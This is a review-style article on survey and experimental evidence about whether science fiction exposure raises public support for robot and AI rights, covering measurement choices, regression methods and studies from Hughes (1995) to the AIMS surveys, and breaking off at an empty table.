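# Does science fiction make people more willing to grant robots rights? The survey and experimental evidence

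## The claim and the kinds of evidence for it

Robot rights are legal or moral entitlements for robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as protection from cruelty or standing to sue. Government action on robot rights has so far been mostly symbolic. In 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia, and the European Parliament passed a resolution suggesting that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons". *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) lists both events along with a few similar ones.

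Fiction raised the question of robot rights much earlier. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, a Humanity League campaigns on behalf of robot slaves. The play also spread the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for forced labour. Many writers have since assumed that watching a robot plead for its life in fiction makes people more willing to see a mind in a machine, to care what happens to it, and eventually to support laws that protect it.

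Scholars often mention science fiction when they write about robot rights. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, searched 270 academic works on the moral treatment of artificial beings and found the phrase "science fiction" in 101 of them and the name of Isaac Asimov, the writer of robot stories, in 71. These counts describe scholars' writing and don't show whether films and novels influence anyone else. That is an empirical question, and Harris and Anthis found only a few psychological studies of public attitudes when they reviewed 294 works in the field, most of them by philosophers, lawyers and engineers.

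### The links in the claim

The claim has three causal steps. First, exposure to science fiction, either over years of watching and reading or through something a researcher has just shown them, leads people to feel for machines or attribute minds to them. Second, this leads people to give machines moral consideration, which means believing that machines' interests or treatment matter for the machines' own sake. Third, moral consideration leads people to support rights for machines. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold.

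Feeling for a robot and attributing a mind to it are different reactions, though they come at the same step in the chain. A viewer can wince when someone kicks a robot dog and still be sure that it feels nothing. Liking robots is different from both, since many people are fond of their cars without feeling sorry for them or thinking they have minds.

Mind attribution, which psychologists also call mind perception, is the judgement that an entity has mental capacities. Its two dimensions are experience and agency. *Experience* is the capacity to feel. Someone who thinks a lobster suffers in boiling water attributes experience to it. *Agency* is the capacity to plan and act. Someone who thinks a chess program is planning to capture their queen attributes agency to it.

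Moral patiency is the standing of an entity that can be wronged and deserves protection. A newborn baby has it, even though nobody holds babies responsible for what they do. The moral circle is the set of beings that a person or society treats as having this standing, so a country that outlaws cruelty to dogs has brought dogs into its circle. Harris and Anthis treat patiency, the moral circle and rights as partly overlapping topics. They also note that people can credit a machine with a lot of agency but very little patiency, so a story may make robots look clever without making them look vulnerable.

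*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes the usual worry or hope that if more people come to believe AI systems are conscious, they may start to see them as moral patients, and legal rights could follow. Survey answers suggest that many people would give such systems moral consideration but still deny them some rights. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers to imagine an AI system that they were confident had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel. More respondents agreed than disagreed that such a system deserved respect, the protection of the law and the kind of care people give to pets. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting and citizenship, and for "computing rights" such as access to energy.

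The effect also shrinks at each step of a chain like this. In an invented example, a film raises mind attribution by 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). Each standard deviation of mind attribution raises moral consideration by 0.5, and each standard deviation of moral consideration raises support for rights by 0.5. If the effects are linear and the film affects support for rights in no other way, it raises that support by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. A researcher needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4 effect at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 1,600 in each group for the 0.1 effect. So an experiment of ordinary size could easily detect the effect on mind attribution and miss the effect on support for rights, even if the whole claim were true.

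Science fiction may also increase support for robot rights in other ways. Some philosophers, including David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh, base moral consideration on how people treat an entity in social life rather than on what goes on inside it. Others would protect robots for the sake of human society. A film could persuade someone on either ground without convincing them that robots feel anything, so support for rights could change even if a study finds no change in mind attribution.

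### Why stories might work, and why they might not

The main reason to expect an effect is that a story can put its audience in the robot's position. In "The Measure of a Man", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, officers hold a hearing over whether the android Data is Starfleet's property, and regular viewers have by then watched Data for more than a season. Few other sources of information about robots let people get to know one this way. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) discuss why people with more exposure to stories and information about AI also tended to give it more moral consideration, and they cite research showing that narratives are memorable and persuasive.

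A second reason is that most people have seen humanoid robots only on screen, so they have little experience of their own to set against fiction. The best available figures are indirect and come from the AIMS survey, a repeated survey of US adults by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to animals and digital minds. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in late 2024, 71% of the survey's nationally representative sample owned no AI or robotic device. Only 4% had seen someone abuse a robot in person, against 13% who had seen it in a gif or other visual media. But 29% had already had a conversation with a robot or an AI, and that share has probably grown. For chatbots, at least, people now have their own experience to draw on as well as fiction.

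The claim is open to doubt because so many fictional machines are villains, and someone who leaves the cinema afraid of machines may well want them under tighter control. Even *R.U.R.* could count for or against the claim, since Čapek's robots end by staging a massive revolt against their makers. Harris counted the screen titles mentioned in the academic literature and found *Terminator* in 18 works, *Ex Machina* in 17, and *Real Humans*, a series that deals directly with the moral standing of its robots, in 7.

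People who fear machines may still see minds in them, but attribute agency to them rather than experience. Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, plans and fights a war, which takes a great deal of agency, but the films give little reason to think that it can suffer. According to psychological research that Dreksler and colleagues cite, lay people's judgements of moral status depend heavily on whether they believe an entity has subjective experience. If so, a villain story could lead people to attribute more mind to machines without giving them more moral consideration.

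The AIMS data show a hint of this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) compares answers from late 2021 with answers from spring 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents in 2023 reported more exposure to AI narratives, attributed more mind to current AI systems and felt more threatened by them. Support for policies to protect sentient AI did not rise. If anything, it fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Pauketat and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between fear of AI and moral consideration for it. This is weak evidence about fiction, because there were only two waves and much of what people were reading about AI in early 2023 was news.

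### Three ways to test it

In surveys of consumption, people report how much science fiction they watch or read and what they think about machines. These surveys can draw on large samples, and they cover years of exposure, which is what the claim is about. Their weakness is that people choose how much science fiction they consume, and those who choose more may already have been more open to minds unlike their own.

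Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning participants to a robot film or story, to something else, or to nothing, and then comparing the groups' answers. With enough participants, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the film or story caused it. But the experiments are less realistic, because one film or short story is very little exposure compared with a lifetime of them. And if participants fill in the questionnaire straight afterwards, their answers may reflect a short-lived mood.

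In a narrower kind of experiment, participants watch or read about someone hitting, insulting or damaging a robot, while a comparison group sees the robot treated kindly or left alone. Such cruelty is common in sympathetic robot fiction, so these experiments test one element of those stories. Some measure what viewers feel, and others test the "harm-made mind" hypothesis that seeing an entity deliberately harmed leads people to attribute more mind to it. A clip of mistreatment has no plot and no character the audience has come to know, so the results may understate the effect of a good film. They could also overstate it, since many films that show such cruelty also give viewers reasons to fear the robot.

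### How much support there is to move

Any effect of fiction has to act on attitudes that people already hold, and in the United States these are fairly favorable to AI. In the first AIMS wave, in late 2021, about 75% of those who gave an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and about 48% agreed that they belong in the moral circle. In 2023, the figure for respect was 71%, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The gap between respect and legal rights matters for interpreting the experiments, because a film has less room to raise agreement with a mild statement that most people already accept.

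The newest published wave, from November and December 2024, covers 1,099 adults in its representative sample. The average was 3.98 on an index of concern for how people treat sentient AIs, which runs from 1 to 7 with 4 as the neutral midpoint, and 3.81 on an index of willingness to back policies and campaigns for sentient AIs. The average respondent was therefore close to neutral on both. 66% also wanted a ban on developing sentient AI. A person could want the ban for the machines' sake, and in the 2021 data caution about developing sentient AI was uncorrelated with moral consideration for it, so support for a ban isn't clear evidence of hostility. The Sentience Institute ran another wave in 2025 and is researching the effects of AI narratives (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

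Most of these questions ask what an AI would deserve if it were sentient. Only 17% of the 2024 sample believed that any sentient AI existed, while 45% said that none did and 38% were unsure. In a May 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median member of the public put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, and the chance that one would by 2100 at 60%. Fiction could persuade people that machines have minds or soon will, or it could make people more generous towards any machines that do have minds. Questions about "sentient AIs" can detect the second change but would barely detect the first.

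In September 2025, Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* polled 353 people who had used AI for mental-health or emotional support. It found that 38% thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, and another 8% thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to those of humans, while 34% said no AI should have legal rights whatever its abilities. This group is not representative of the country, and the margin of error is almost seven points. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked both AI practitioners and the public about machine consciousness and legal protections, and found at least some support in both groups, enough to call the belief "not an entirely fringe" one. Dreksler and colleagues found far less support for protecting AI systems with subjective experience than for protecting animals or the environment; the level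 was closer to that for protecting businesses.

The baseline also depends on who answers. Much of the research on attitudes to digital minds recruits participants through the online platform Prolific. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 questionnaire to 1,510 people from Prolific, the answers differed significantly from those of the representative sample on 82% of the items. The Prolific group had more exposure to stories and information about AI but showed less moral concern. It averaged 3.79 on the index of concern for how people treat sentient AIs, about a fifth of a point below the representative sample. Random assignment protects comparisons within an experiment from this problem, but the gap helps in judging the size of an effect. If a film shifted viewers' scores by a fifth of a point, its effect would be about as large as that of changing the recruitment method.

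## How exposure and attitudes are measured

Researchers who study science fiction and robot rights need to measure both how much science fiction a person has consumed and how that person regards machines. They can measure each in several ways, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same people.

### Measuring exposure

The simplest way to measure exposure is to ask people how often they watch science fiction films or programmes, with answers that run up to "nearly every day". The question takes seconds to answer and covers a long-standing habit. But people's estimates of their own viewing are rough, and someone who only reads science fiction novels is counted as having no exposure. Much science fiction also has no robots in it, so someone who watches stories about time travel and alien invasions gets the same score as someone who spends the same hours watching stories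 about androids.

A checklist of films partly solves this problem, because recognising a title is easier than estimating a frequency. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked people which of twelve films with robots as main characters they had seen. A tick on the list doesn't show how recently or how often someone saw a film, or whether they finished it, and Riek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for any of this. Checklists also go out of date. The most recent film the paper names is from 2009, so someone who grew up watching *Ex Machina* and *Westworld* could score zero.

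Riek and colleagues also sorted the films by whether they portrayed their robots positively or negatively. This distinction matters because the claim is mostly about sympathetic robots, but the sorting is debatable. They describe six films as positive but name only five. They class *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* as negative, though it tries hard to make the audience pity its main character, a robot boy whose adoptive mother abandons him in a forest.

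Sci-fi fan identity is how much a person sees being a science fiction fan as part of who they are. *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) measured it with four items, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items in a scale, was 0.91. This is high, since researchers usually want at least 0.7.

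High reliability shows that the four items correlate, but not that they measure exposure. Pauketat and Anthis expected fans to give AIs more moral consideration because science fiction is full of stories about AI, yet a person can be glad to be a fan without having watched or read any science fiction for years. The sample item is also awkward for non-fans, who can't sensibly say how glad they are to be fans.

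*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, which instead used the single item "I am a sci-fi fan." A single item is easier to answer, but there are no others to check it against. The researchers placed it after the questions about AI so that it wouldn't influence the answers. In the 2022 study, participants rated their fan identity before they said how people should treat machines, so the fans may already have had fictional robots in mind.

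Transportation is how absorbed a person becomes in a story. Researchers typically measure it by asking viewers how mentally and emotionally immersed they feel. This captures a difference that counting films misses, since two people can watch the same film and be absorbed to different degrees. In an experiment, researchers can ask about a story that participants have just finished, but survey respondents have to average over everything they remember, so their answers may mostly reflect how much they like the genre. In some surveys, researchers also ask only regular viewers the question and give everyone else a zero, which makes the score partly another measure of viewing.

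The broadest measure of exposure comes from the AIMS survey. In its 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues asked how often people read or watch material about robots or AI, giving examples that included films and comics but also news, product descriptions and journal papers. They averaged this answer with how often the person interacts with AI devices, and called the result exposure to AI narratives. So when AIMS reports link "narratives" to moral consideration, the link could come from fiction, news, technical reading or hands-on use. Pauketat and Anthis built a similar index in 2022, and its two halves correlated at only 0.40, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

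### Measuring attitudes

Pauketat and Anthis gave nearly all the outcome measures in this field to the same 283 Americans, so their data show how closely each one correlates with support for rights. The table lists the measures from most to least closely correlated, except for the last row, which comes from other research. That row is last because its items are about comfort around robots rather than how to treat them.

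| Outcome | Sample item or task | Reliability (alpha) | Correlation with support for listed rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for listed rights | "No cruel punishment or treatment should be inflicted on completely autonomous robots/AI." | 0.89 | – |
| Moral exclusion | "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too" (agreement lowers the score) | 0.91 | −0.81 |
| Intention to campaign | "I would join an online campaign against the discrimination of robots/AI" | 0.93 | 0.77 |
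| Value of future machines' feelings | Are their feelings worth the same as human feelings? | single item | 0.72 |
| Mind attribution, future machines | Rate their capacity for "having feelings" | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Mind attribution, current machines | Rate their capacity for "thinking analytically" | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Moral expansiveness | Place "robots" in the inner circle of moral concern, the outer circle, the fringes or outside | 0.80 | 0.30 |
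| Donation | Give away any part of a $2 bonus | single choice | 0.13 |
| Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale | "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot" | 0.80 | not measured |

The items on rights come from *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), in which Lima, Kim and colleagues asked how far people agreed, on a five-point scale, that machines should have each of 11 rights: to sue and be sued, hold assets, enter contracts, hold copyright, speak freely, have a nationality, choose an occupation, receive pay, have privacy, stay alive, and be free from cruel treatment. A person could support several of these rights without giving robots any moral consideration. For example, one argument for letting a robot hold assets is that a court could then fine it. One argument for banning cruelty to robots, which Lima and colleagues cite, is that people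 who get used to it may become cruel to each other.

Wording also affects the answers. Lima and colleagues phrased each right in three ways, and some rights won more support when phrased indirectly, as in "No one should be able to turn off or kill AI programs", than when the word "right" was included. Pauketat and Anthis averaged six items from this list, so someone who wants only a ban on cruelty can get the same score as someone who mildly favours everything.

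Moral exclusion and intention to campaign correlate most strongly with support for rights, but the format probably explains part of that. For all three measures, people agreed or disagreed with statements that favoured machines, so anyone who tends to agree with statements in general would look pro-machine on all of them. The campaign measure originally included three statements less favourable to machines, such as willingness to sign a petition to protect people from harmful robots, but Pauketat and Anthis dropped them because the answers didn't fit with the rest. People also answered the fan identity scale by agreeing or disagreeing, so the same tendency could make fans look more supportive of rights than they are.

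For mind attribution, people rated six capacities from 0 to 100. Three were emotional, roughly matching experience, and three were cognitive, roughly matching agency. A respondent who gives machines 90 for thinking and 10 for feeling has the same average, 50, as one who gives 50 for everything. Averaging would therefore hide the pattern if a villain such as Skynet led people to attribute more agency to machines but no more experience, as it might. Researchers testing the claim about fiction should report the two dimensions separately.

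The moral expansiveness scale has a similar problem, because only two of its 12 entities are machines. The others include a family member, a refugee, a murderer, a chicken and an apple tree. People place each entity in a circle of moral concern worth 0 to 3 points, and the researchers add up the points. Someone could leave robots and AI outside the moral boundary and still score 30 out of 36. That probably explains why this measure is less closely associated with support for robot rights than mind attribution is, even though moral concern is nearer to rights in the causal chain.

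Donations measure actual behaviour and cost participants money, while promising to join a campaign is free. Participants in the 2022 study could keep their $2 bonus or give some of it to one of five organisations, and they gave 29 cents on average. However, none of the five was a robot-rights group, and the donations were mostly on behalf of animals. Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund attracted the most donations, and the strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricted animal products.

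The Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale (NARS) instead measures how negatively people view robots, with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues in Japan based its 14 items on people's own descriptions of their anxieties about robots. In *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues tested an English version on 28 people at a British university. They had to drop three items to reach a reliability of 0.80, including the confusing "The word 'robot' means nothing to me". The remaining items also grouped differently from those in the Japanese original, though 28 people are far too few to establish how a scale's items group. Riek and colleagues used this 11-item version.

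Syrdal and colleagues tested the scale with a real robot, which brought participants a pen in a mock living room. Those who scored higher on items about actual encounters felt less comfortable when the robot came close, with correlations of about 0.45. This supports NARS as a measure of unease, but NARS is a poor measure of moral consideration, because a person can be relaxed around a robot that they regard as an appliance. Agreeing with the item "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions" counts as a negative attitude, yet people who fear that such robots would suffer have good reason to agree. Still, Lima and colleagues found more support for rights among people with less negative scores on an adapted part of NARS.

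The AIMS survey has its own items on most of these outcomes, such as "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", and it lets people answer "no opinion". In 2021, about 17% did so on a typical item about the treatment of sentient AIs. Pauketat and colleagues excluded these people from percentages but counted them as neutral in averages, so some of the apparent neutrality in AIMS averages is a lack of any opinion.

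### Which machines people have in mind

When a survey question about "robots" doesn't specify a date, respondents must decide whether to imagine present or future machines. Most real robots clean floors or work in factories, while most fictional ones live in the future. The AIMS definition includes both, covering robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains that "may exist now or in the future". A science fiction fan who reads this may picture the android Data while someone else pictures a robot vacuum cleaner. The fan would then express more concern even if both would treat any given machine identically.

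Pauketat and Anthis reduced this problem by asking about current and future machines separately. Mind attribution averaged 36 out of 100 for machines that existed in 2021 and 55 for future ones, and the two scores correlated at 0.57. The gap arose because people expected future machines to have more emotional capacity; they rated the thinking abilities of both similarly. A film could therefore change what viewers expect of future androids without changing their view of current machines. Answers about "current" machines also go out of date, and these were collected before ChatGPT was released.

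Surveys also need separate questions for robots and chatbots. The 2021 AIMS wave measured moral concern for 11 kinds of AI, including human-like companion robots, factory robots, video game characters and language algorithms, and concern varied between them. In 2023 the supplement covered 14 capacities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Respondents who thought these models were friendly with humans tended to credit them with analytical thinking, but seeing them as friendly was much less closely linked to believing they had feelings. If that holds for robots, a story about a friendly robot may not persuade people that it can feel.

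Lima and colleagues, however, randomly assigned people to answer about "robots" or "AI programs" and found no significant difference in support for rights. Both groups were thinking about future machines, though, and in 2020 few people had held a long conversation with a chatbot. Today many more people have a specific program in mind.

The 2023 supplement repeated several of the main survey's moral questions without the word "sentient". Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found more agreement with statements about sentient AIs than with statements about all AIs.

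### Two invented respondents

Ana watches science fiction most evenings because her partner chooses what to put on. She half-follows it, wouldn't call herself a fan, and thinks of robots as appliances. Ben has loved Asimov's robot stories since he was fourteen and goes to a convention every year, but he has small children and rarely watches anything. He uses AI at work and reads about it daily. He expects future robots to have feelings, and the idea makes him uneasy because he thinks people will mistreat them.

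| Measure (range) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of viewing (0–3) | 3 | 0 |
| Films seen from a list of twelve | 9 | 3 |
| Sci-fi fan identity (1–7) | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Transportation, with zero for people who rarely watch (0–3) | 1 | 0 |
| AIMS-style exposure index (0–5) | 2.5 | 5 |
| NARS, 11 items (11–55, higher is more negative) | 20 | 35 |
| Feelings attributed to current machines (0–100) | 5 | 10 |
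| Feelings attributed to future machines (0–100) | 20 | 80 |
| Support for listed rights (1–5) | 1.5 | 4 |

Suppose that 100 people like Ana and 100 like Ben take part in two studies. One team compares films seen with NARS scores and finds that people who have seen more robot films have warmer attitudes to robots. The other team compares films seen with support for rights and finds that the same people are less willing to grant them. Neither team has made a mistake, but if both measured fan identity instead of films seen, their results would reverse, with fans more negative about robots and more supportive of their rights.

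A third team could measure fan identity, ask only whether current machines have feelings, and conclude that science fiction hardly matters, because the scores are 10 and 5. A team interested in absorption would give Ben a zero, although he is the one who cries at films about robots.

Fans presumably watch more science fiction than other people do, so real studies should not disagree this badly. Researchers could measure how much more fans watch by including a viewing question and the fan identity scale in the same survey.

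## Surveys linking science fiction to support for machine rights

*Aliens, Technology and Freedom* (Hughes, 1995) found that people who consumed more science fiction were considerably more willing to grant human rights to a computer that "thinks like a human being" and posed no threat to humans. The data came from a long questionnaire that several hundred Americans involved in environmental causes or medical ethics received by post in September 1992. Respondents indicated how far they agreed that such a computer should have human rights. Many of the other questions were about abortion, euthanasia and animal experiments.

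Hughes expected this because science fiction had changed. In older stories, non-human minds were mostly monsters or conquerors, but from the 1960s writers increasingly treated them as possible fellow citizens. Hughes's examples include "Segregationist", a 1968 story in which Asimov likened denying robots citizenship to racial segregation, and the *Star Trek* hearing that the android Data wins.

If these stories teach that moral worth depends on the mind rather than the body, people who absorb that lesson should apply it beyond robots. Hughes therefore also predicted that science fiction consumers would be more supportive of abortion rights and animal rights, especially for more intelligent animals. He expected them to value the lives of people with physical disabilities more than those of people with cognitive disabilities. Testing these predictions can help show whether consumers hold a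 general principle about minds or just a favourable view of machines.

### Human rights for a thinking computer

Hughes asked people whether they read science fiction novels or watched science fiction films rarely, sometimes or often, and whether they watched *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which was still on the air. Hughes combined the answers into a four-point scale of consumption from "none" to "high", so nobody could reach the top group without watching a series that repeatedly portrayed its android sympathetically. The findings are therefore about people whose science fiction included a good deal of sympathy for machines. A scale based on the *Terminator* films might have produced a weaker link.

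Science fiction consumption correlated with support for the computer's rights at 0.41. That is large by the benchmarks suggested in an analysis that Pauketat and colleagues cite, which count a correlation of about 0.16 as medium and one of about 0.41 as large. The analysis covered preregistered psychology studies, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data. Around 250 people answered both questions, so chance is not a plausible explanation for Hughes's result.

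However, heavy consumers were also younger (37 on average, against 47 for people who consumed no science fiction) and more enthusiastic about technology. Hughes therefore ran regressions, which estimate how strongly each predictor is associated with an outcome when the other predictors are held constant. Researchers often report this as a standardised coefficient (β), the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor. Hughes tried age, gender, sample group and related attitudes as predictors and reported the best-fitting model.

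In the model, science fiction consumption was the strongest predictor of support for the computer's rights (β = 0.30), ahead of enthusiasm for technology (0.22) and social libertarianism (0.18). Hughes measured social libertarianism with questions about religion, drug laws and gay people's access to reproductive technology. If the relationship is linear, the "high" group would be about 0.8 standard deviations more supportive than the "none" group, other things being equal.

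### Animals, fetuses and disabled people

Science fiction consumption was also associated with support for animal rights. The raw correlation was only 0.14, but β was 0.25 once Hughes included other predictors. Controls usually shrink a relationship, but this one grew because attitudes to technology had masked part of it. Science fiction consumers tended to like technology (a correlation of 0.26), and people who liked technology tended to oppose animal rights (−0.47). Controlling for that attitude alone gives a β of (0.14 + 0.47 × 0.26) / (1 − 0.26²), or about 0.28, which is close to the β Hughes found.

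The prediction about cleverer animals also held. Hughes asked which animals researchers should be allowed to use in painful and fatal experiments, and support for protecting them rose more steeply from fish to dolphins among heavy consumers of science fiction than among other people. The predictions about abortion and disability failed. Consumption had almost no correlation with support for abortion rights (0.04) or with ranking physically disabled people above cognitively disabled people (−0.06). Hughes considers the second result good news, since science fiction consumers wanted to protect intelligent non-humans without wanting to withdraw protection from humans with severe cognitive disabilities. The animal result fits the theory that consumers had learned a general rule about minds, but the results on abortion and disability don't.

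Support for machine rights and animal rights was also unrelated (−0.04). Typical supporters of the computer's rights were social liberals who liked technology, while typical supporters of animal rights were suspicious of it. So in 1992, support for machine rights doesn't seem to have been part of a wider concern for all non-humans. But in the 2021 AIMS survey, Pauketat and colleagues reported that people who gave more moral consideration to animals and the environment also gave more to sentient AIs.

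Hughes calls his respondents "a very unusual set of Americans". He deliberately chose activists and ethicists because he expected them to have more consistent opinions than the general public. He received replies from 133 of the 238 environmentalists he approached and 145 of the 239 people in medical ethics. The paper gives the response rate for the medical ethics group as 71%, but 145 of 239 is 61%, so at least one of the paper's figures must be a misprint.

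Hughes's question specified that the computer was harmless and thought like a human, which removed two common reasons for refusing it rights. But "human rights" is a lot to grant, and someone who wanted only to ban cruelty to the computer might have disagreed. Science fiction consumers were more willing to give full rights to such a machine. The survey doesn't show whether they would also have favored more protection for an ordinary one.

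### Fan identity and future machines

Pauketat and Anthis measured how strongly people identified as science fiction fans rather than how much of it they consumed. Before collecting data from 283 Americans, they predicted that people who identified more strongly as fans would give AIs more moral consideration. They printed full regression results for three of their nine outcomes.

The first was mind attribution to future machines. Each extra point on the seven-point identity scale was associated with a mind attribution score 4.3 points higher out of 100 (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.0). The model therefore predicts a score about 26 points higher for someone at the top of the identity scale than for someone at the bottom. The β was 0.30, the same as Hughes found for consumption and the computer's rights, though the two studies controlled for different variables.

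Fan identity was a slightly stronger predictor of moral exclusion, the tendency to deny that standards such as fairness apply to machines. Stronger fans excluded machines less (β = −0.36). The average participant leaned towards exclusion, scoring 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Each extra point of fan identity went with a drop of 0.38 in exclusion, so the predicted gap between people with the lowest and highest possible fan identity scores was about 2.3 points, enough to separate someone who leans towards exclusion from someone who leans against it.

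For moral expansiveness, β was 0.07 and not statistically significant. Only two of the 12 entities on this scale are machines, so a fan who moved both "robots" and "AI" one circle closer would add 2 points to a total out of 36. The confidence interval allows for a difference of up to 3.7 points between the strongest and weakest fans, so fans may well have placed machines closer. The result is better evidence on whether fans are more generous to everyone. That should have raised their scores for refugees, chickens and coral reefs too, and there was little sign of it.

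The outcomes closest to the claim are support for listed rights and intention to campaign for machines. Pauketat and Anthis name fan identity as one of four strong and consistent predictors of both. The other three were positive emotions towards AIs, techno-animism (the belief that technological objects can have something like a spirit) and substratism (prejudice against machines because they are made of silicon rather than living tissue). Since support for listed rights is so closely related to moral exclusion, fan identity's coefficient for rights was probably not far from 0.36 in magnitude.

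A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could have inflated some of these links, but it is unlikely to explain all of them, because fan identity also predicted how participants rated the minds of future machines. They gave those ratings on sliders from "not at all" to "very much" rather than by agreeing or disagreeing with statements.

### Why the order of the predictors matters

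The coefficients for fan identity come from a hierarchical regression, in which researchers add predictors in steps. Pauketat and Anthis used six steps:

1. demographics, including politics, diet and frequency of exposure to AI
2. future orientation and a preference for abstract thinking
3. fan identity and social dominance orientation, which is a preference for some groups to rank above others
4. wider beliefs and traits, including openness to experience, global citizenship and techno-animism
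5. attitudes to technology, including substratism and a sense of threat
6. emotions towards AIs

The researchers reported each predictor's coefficient from the step at which it entered the model. The coefficients for fan identity therefore control for social dominance orientation and every predictor in the first two steps, but not for any predictor added in steps 4 to 6.

Controlling for how much people like technology can substantially lower the β for fan identity, as an invented example shows. In it, fan identity correlates with support for rights at 0.35, and liking technology correlates with support for rights at 0.5 and with fan identity at 0.4. When fan identity is the only predictor, its β is 0.35. Adding liking technology to the model lowers that β to (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²), or about 0.18. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares fans with non-fans regardless of how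 much they like technology, while the second compares those who like it equally.

In the real data on moral exclusion, demographics explained 13% of the differences between people, and the step containing fan identity added 11 percentage points. Nearly all of those 11 points must come from fan identity, since social dominance orientation, also in that step, had a β of only 0.02. The three later steps added another 46 points. Some of what they measure probably overlaps with being a fan, and this design attributes any overlap to fan identity because it entered before them.

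Pauketat and Anthis justify the order by arguing that attitudes to technology build on more general beliefs, which in turn build on basic traits and social identities. The order is debatable for openness to experience, which psychologists usually treat as a basic trait and which could lead someone to science fiction. Openness made little difference when it entered in step 4, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.04 for all three outcomes. But it was measured with only two questions, and a better measure might have mattered more.

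A model with all the predictors wouldn't give a fair estimate either. One item on the substratism scale, "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", is very close to the moral exclusion that the model is supposed to explain. Controlling for substratism would mean comparing fans only with non-fans who rank machines equally low, which would hide most of any real difference. The printed figures are best read as the gap between fans and demographically similar non-fans, without adjusting for their other beliefs.

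The first step also creates a problem for the claim about stories. Its exposure index, which combines media and use of AI devices, predicted more mind attribution to future machines (β = 0.19) and less moral exclusion (β = −0.19). Fan identity, added two steps later, was associated with pro-machine attitudes even among people with equal scores on this index. Perhaps the fans' exposure included more fiction and less news, but it is also possible that something about the people who become fans matters more than the stories.

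### The AIMS surveys

The AIMS surveys used larger and more representative samples, but their measures of exposure are less useful. In the 2021 wave of 1,232 adults, Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to narratives and information about AI predicted five of six indices of moral consideration, while owning a robotic or AI device predicted none. They suggest that narratives, messaging and information may shape public opinion and policy more than ownership does.

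This finding is weaker evidence that fiction matters than it sounds, because the exposure index also counts use of AI devices. It shows only that ownership doesn't predict moral consideration when a measure of use and information is also included. The six indices are also less alike than their shared label suggests. One measures support for banning the development of sentient AI and related technologies, and that support didn't correlate with moral consideration.

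In the 2023 supplement, Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,099 adults how strongly they agreed that they were science fiction fans. Those who agreed more strongly tended to show more support for a "bill of rights" protecting the well-being of sentient AIs. They also tended to be more concerned about how people treat AIs, to trust AIs more and to feel more positive emotions towards them. These are simple correlations, with no adjustment for age, politics or any other factor.

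Even so, they make it less likely that question order produced the 2022 result, since the relationship still appeared when the question about being a fan came after those about AI. It also appeared in a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, although these respondents too came from survey panels.

The supplement also bears on Pauketat and colleagues' suggestion that some of the public's fear of AI might come from science fiction. Respondents who agreed that "Reality matches science fiction" saw slightly more risk from AI, but this belief was more closely related to trusting AIs and feeling positive about them. These results don't rule out the possibility that fictional villains make people more hostile to machines.

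### Expectations of a future with sentient AI

A later analysis shows how much the relationship with exposure can shrink when researchers control for many other variables. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) pooled the main AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023, for a total of 2,401 respondents. Participants imagined a world in which sentient AIs were widespread and made six forecasts about it on a scale from 1 to 5. Three were about how people would treat the AIs, and three about whether the AIs' welfare and rights would matter as social issues.

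Most respondents had little exposure to AI, averaging 1.2 on an index from 0 ("never") to 5 ("daily"). Those with more exposure were more likely to forecast that advocacy for AI rights would be necessary, with a correlation of 0.34. The association was weaker (β = 0.10) in a regression that included demographics, mind attribution, techno-animism, perceived threat and several other predictors. The regression predicts that someone with daily exposure would score less than half a point higher on this forecast than an otherwise similar person with none.

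| Forecast about a world with sentient AIs | Correlation with exposure | β with other predictors held fixed |
|---|---|---|
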